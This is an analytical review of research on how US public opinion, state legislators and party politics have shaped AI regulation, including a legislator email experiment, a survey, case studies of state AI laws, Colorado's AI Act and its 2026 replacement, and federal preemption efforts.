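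Most people also want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 68% of respondents and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Schiff suggested as one explanation that the public cares more about innovation than about ethical risks. That may have been true of his Twitter users, but it doesn't seem true of the country now.

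Showing that Congress responds to public opinion would take repeated surveys to compare with its bills and votes. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running survey of American attitudes to AI. The Annenberg centre has made a start by interviewing 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their views on regulation barely changed, but opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. A change that fast would be a good test of whether politicians respond to public opinion.

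### The safety frame

Worry about losing control of AI fits none of Schiff's three frames well. He notes that an "AI safety" frame gained ground in the 2020s, combining parts of the ethics frame with fears for humanity's survival. In August 2023, Lenhart's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* described the new talk of "near-term" and "existential" risks in Congress as the major shift of the previous few months.

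Schiff did not measure safety separately, and his list of ethics keywords covers it only in part. The list includes "safe", "threat" and "human control", so tweets about keeping AI under human control and tweets about biased hiring software both count as ethics. A tweet saying that superintelligence could kill everyone contains none of his keywords and would have no frame. This gap probably made little difference in 2019, but it would now, because the bills on superintelligence that members of Congress introduced in 2026 are framed around safety.

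The two kinds of concern can lead to different laws. Someone worried about bias may want a company to test its hiring software on different groups of applicants, while someone worried about loss of control may want the government to stop the company from building a more powerful model. The public seems open to the second kind of measure too. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported federal power to block a risky one. To find out whether such views are moving Congress, a researcher would first need to build a separate keyword list for safety.

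## What moved and divided state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to run an experiment on state legislators. Because they decided who received which message, they avoided a problem with weekly tweet counts, which could not show who was following whose lead. They wanted to know whether a story could draw as much attention to a technical subject as expert information could, and whether legislators would respond more to AI presented as a competition or as an ethical problem.

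### The email experiment

The pair emailed the country's roughly 7,300 state legislative offices to invite them to a webinar on AI that December. Each office was randomly assigned one of six emails. There were three kinds, each with a competition version and an ethics version. As Schiff and Schiff explain in an article for general readers, some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Others gave neutral facts about AI and came with a fact sheet. The control group got background on the think tank and a link to its website.

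An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and narratives raised it by 34%, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. The article for general readers puts the gain from narratives at 30%.

These gains are relative, so they can look larger than they are. If, hypothetically, 5% of the control group engaged, the rates would be 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for narratives, or about 34 and 41 extra offices in groups of about 2,400. The margin of error on the gap between those two rates would be about 1.4 percentage points, several times the gap itself. So narratives did about as well as expert information, but a modest advantage for either could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

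The comparison with the control group is harder to interpret. Readers have a clearer idea of what they'll find when a link leads to a story about a wrongful arrest than when it leads to an organisation's website, so part of the gain may come simply from having something worth clicking on.

The two frames did equally well, regardless of party. But the competition emails covered both AI's economic and its geopolitical implications, which Schiff elsewhere separates into innovation and competition, so the experiment can't show which one legislators cared about. Party may also matter on other subjects. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports that it did in a similar trial with material on behavioural health.

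Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws. The weak response from legislatures with fewer resources is a problem for anyone hoping to inform legislators cheaply by email, since those legislatures probably need the information most. Both patterns are correlations, because researchers cannot randomly assign legislators to states.

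A click shows that somebody, possibly an aide, paid attention to an email. But a legislator can read a whole story and still dislike the policy it supports, and none of the three measures records a bill or a vote. Schiff wrote in his dissertation that narratives can be used to "influence legislators about AI policy", but clicks and webinar attendance can't establish that.

The narrower finding about attention has some later support. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes research at Penn State in which policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use when the senders wrote about their own experience of it.

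### What legislators said in a survey

In December 2021 the Schiffs and Robin Jacobson, a political scientist at the University of Puget Sound, wrote to the legislators again and asked them to complete a survey. They got 129 responses from 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas took part.

Jacobson and colleagues found the parties close together on some questions and far apart on others.

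| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

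Legislators had to choose between the statement in the first row and the view that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks will not be too hard to address. Given that choice, most legislators in both parties put ethics ahead of innovation. They disagreed about how firmly government should act and about the use of AI by the police and the army.

The large gaps in the table are more trustworthy than the small ones. The sample has only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps between the parties of roughly 18 points or more. The Democrats' extra nine points on privacy could be noise or the beginning of a real division. Republicans were also 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, and people who answer a survey about AI are presumably more interested in it than their colleagues. The finding that 96% support the careful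 management of AI means little, because hardly anyone would oppose it.

### Five laws and four partisan triggers

A survey answer doesn't commit a legislator to anything, so Jacobson and the Schiffs also studied how legislators handled real bills. They found 19 AI laws that states passed from 2019 to 2022. Most of these encouraged AI, set up a study or built government expertise. The researchers focused on laws that regulated AI, because the parties usually disagree over regulation and agreement would be more surprising. They read the testimony, debates and votes on five of these laws, treating the two from Illinois as one case. They left out a sixth, on facial recognition in Alabama, because its records were hard to get and it covered the same subject as one of Colorado's laws.

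| Law | What it covers | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software used in deciding whom to release before trial | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | AI that reviews video job interviews | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | AI that alone decides who gets an in-person interview | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurers' use of AI | Along party lines |
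| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition in government, including police and schools | Republicans split |

To explain why some of these bills divided the parties, the study proposes four "partisan triggers".

The first is a competing definition of the problem. In Idaho, Republican Representative Greg Chaney sponsored a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant. Supporters first argued that such software allowed racial bias. Another representative denied any such bias, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys called it "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the unfairness of cash bail. Chaney then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor, and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias, kept one for public access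 to its documentation, and passed the bill unanimously.

Policy tools can also divide the parties. The 2019 Illinois law only required employers to tell applicants that AI would review their interviews and to get their consent. A Republican on the House floor called it a good "personal protection bill". Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. It had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but some of his colleagues thought it an unacceptable burden on small businesses. The amendment also moved the subject from privacy to racial bias, so either the reporting requirement or the new subject could have lost it votes.

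The third trigger is who takes part in the debate. When Colorado debated an insurance bill in 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or wanted it radically changed, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics backed a bill to limit facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. The state's police chiefs wanted a pause on new purchases until there were rules. With the likely users of the software divided, Republicans also split over the bill.

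Companies can also push Republicans toward regulation if AI threatens their business. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft Idaho's bill. Its members lose customers if courts use software to release more people without bail. Chaney's case for transparency therefore had the support of a well-organised industry, and that support may explain the unanimous vote as much as his change of argument does.

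Finally, it matters which policy subsystem an issue falls under, meaning an area such as education or criminal justice with its own interest groups, preferred solutions and long-running disputes. Colorado's 2022 bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to treat as another fight over policing. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Legislators who had opposed the bill became interested because the discussion was now about government's use of AI in general.

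The researchers call this subsystem shopping, the strategic effort to place an issue where it will meet less opposition. In the older idea of venue shopping, a campaigner chooses between institutions, for example by going to court after losing in the legislature. A subsystem shopper can instead stay in the same legislature and change what the bill is about.

The idea is useful, but the cases show where legislators placed an issue more clearly than whether they did so strategically. Colorado's sponsors may have included schools to win over Republicans, or because schools were buying facial recognition. Hearings and votes look the same either way, but interviews with the sponsors would help distinguish the two.

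### Why compromise was possible, and how far to trust the explanation

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI was new enough for legislators to define it in several ways, and that it was not yet associated with either party. This let threatened industries and respected academics bring the parties together around modest rules. The researchers expect agreement to become harder as AI becomes tied to issues the parties already fight over, developers learn to lobby, and legislators move on to stricter rules. They also suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted disclosure as a first step, and Republicans to avoid anything stronger.

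The Illinois case partly supports this suspicion, because agreement weakened as soon as the requirements grew. But most of the evidence that AI became more partisan comes from after the study period, such as Vice President JD Vance's remark in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Five laws are also too few to separate the effects of four triggers. The two Colorado laws had different witnesses and belonged to different subsystems, and one regulates private companies while the other regulates government. Any of these differences could explain why the law on private companies divided the parties completely and the law on government did not. Idaho's law had a Republican sponsor in a legislature that Republicans dominated, so his Republican colleagues could vote for it without supporting the other party's bill.

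Studying only enacted laws probably makes cooperation look more common than it was. A bill that split the parties could still pass in Colorado, where Democrats had the majority, but in a divided legislature it would probably have failed and been left out of the study. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot see triggers that stopped a bill from passing. The natural way to test their theory would be to study failed bills.

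### How legislators voted across the states

A second group of political scientists, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), studied failed bills as well as enacted ones. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* began with 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states had enacted 27. One of the four researchers also works at Purdue, but neither Schiff took part. The study used the same national database of bills as the polarization study, so their material overlaps.

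Two coders read the bills and separated those on consumer protection from the rest, which were mostly about economic development. A bill counted as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or said that AI should promote equal opportunity. This split is close to the one between the ethics and innovation frames. The researchers then analysed more than 1,700 individual votes that legislators cast when 32 bills came to a final vote.

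On consumer protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. This gap is evidence of a partisan division, but most Republicans still voted for these bills. Conservatives were also less likely to vote yes, even allowing for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a clear difference. Bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so the bills that most divided the parties had probably failed earlier.

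The 84% average for consumer protection bills could also hide differences between subjects. If the polarization study is right, Republicans should readily support a bill on transparency and resist one on racial discrimination. Splitting the votes by subject would be a fairly easy way to test this, though there may be too few votes to settle much.

Parinandi and colleagues also found that partisanship grew faster in votes on AI than in votes on other subjects. By 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. But the formula in a footnote compares only the size of each party's majority, not which way it voted, so a perfect party-line vote would score zero, just like a unanimous one. That may be a misprint. Even if the formula were correct, there were only 32 votes over four years, so a few bills could create a trend.

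When Grossmann interviewed him in August 2025, Srinivas Parinandi said both parties saw AI as an area for investment, and he did not describe it as a polarized issue. He thought many Democrats had become hesitant to restrict the industry, and gave the example of Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who wanted to attract data centres.

### Colorado's AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on "algorithmic discrimination", or unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions about things like jobs and insurance. The law required developers and users of these systems to reduce the risk of such discrimination, and required users to document impact assessments. It therefore combined a problem definition and a kind of policy tool that would be expected to divide the parties, based on the polarization study.

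The law never took effect in that form, and both Republicans and the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, wanted it changed. According to Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Polis asked legislators to rewrite it so that it "does not hamper development and expansion of new technologies". In a 2025 special session, they only postponed it until the end of June 2026. A theory about conflict between parties does not easily explain why Polis used the innovation frame against a law from his own state.

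On 14 May 2026 Colorado repealed its AI Act and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) reports that the new law is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its effects on people.

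Even the narrower version has opponents. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued over the old law in April and that enforcement was on hold in October. Technology and banking groups were among those that asked the state's attorney general to reconsider his draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. They objected that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply. In 2022, by comparison, Clearview AI and one trade association were almost the only opponents of the facial recognition bill.

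### Federal attempts to override state laws

While Colorado was rewriting its law, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. The House passed a moratorium in 2025, but it did not become law, and a second attempt in Congress also failed. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order calling for a single federal standard, and in March 2026 the White House set out what it wanted Congress to enact. The administration argued that a "patchwork" of state laws endangered innovation and national security, and it attacked "woke" laws in Democratic states.

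According to Hayden, the administration's examples were Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act mainly addresses catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, so the partisan label was being applied well beyond discrimination laws.

The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that states were going in fifty different directions and cited 1,200 bills. In his memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, Hayden replies that most bills fail and most that pass place no duties on companies. He examined 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, specifically regulated the developers or users of AI. His count is a good answer to the 1,200 figure but weaker evidence about the burden on companies, because a single strict law in a state as large as California can affect how a company does business everywhere.

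Hayden's memo is also a sign that the dispute divides conservatives. He accepts that a federal standard could be useful but objects to the broad versions that technology lobbyists have sought, which he thinks could also have ended state protections on social media. He prefers a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Texas and Utah, both Republican states, already regulate chatbots, as does California. Legislators who treat chatbots as a question of child safety can still find allies in both parties, much as Idaho legislators did when they stopped arguing about racial bias and asked to see how the software worked.
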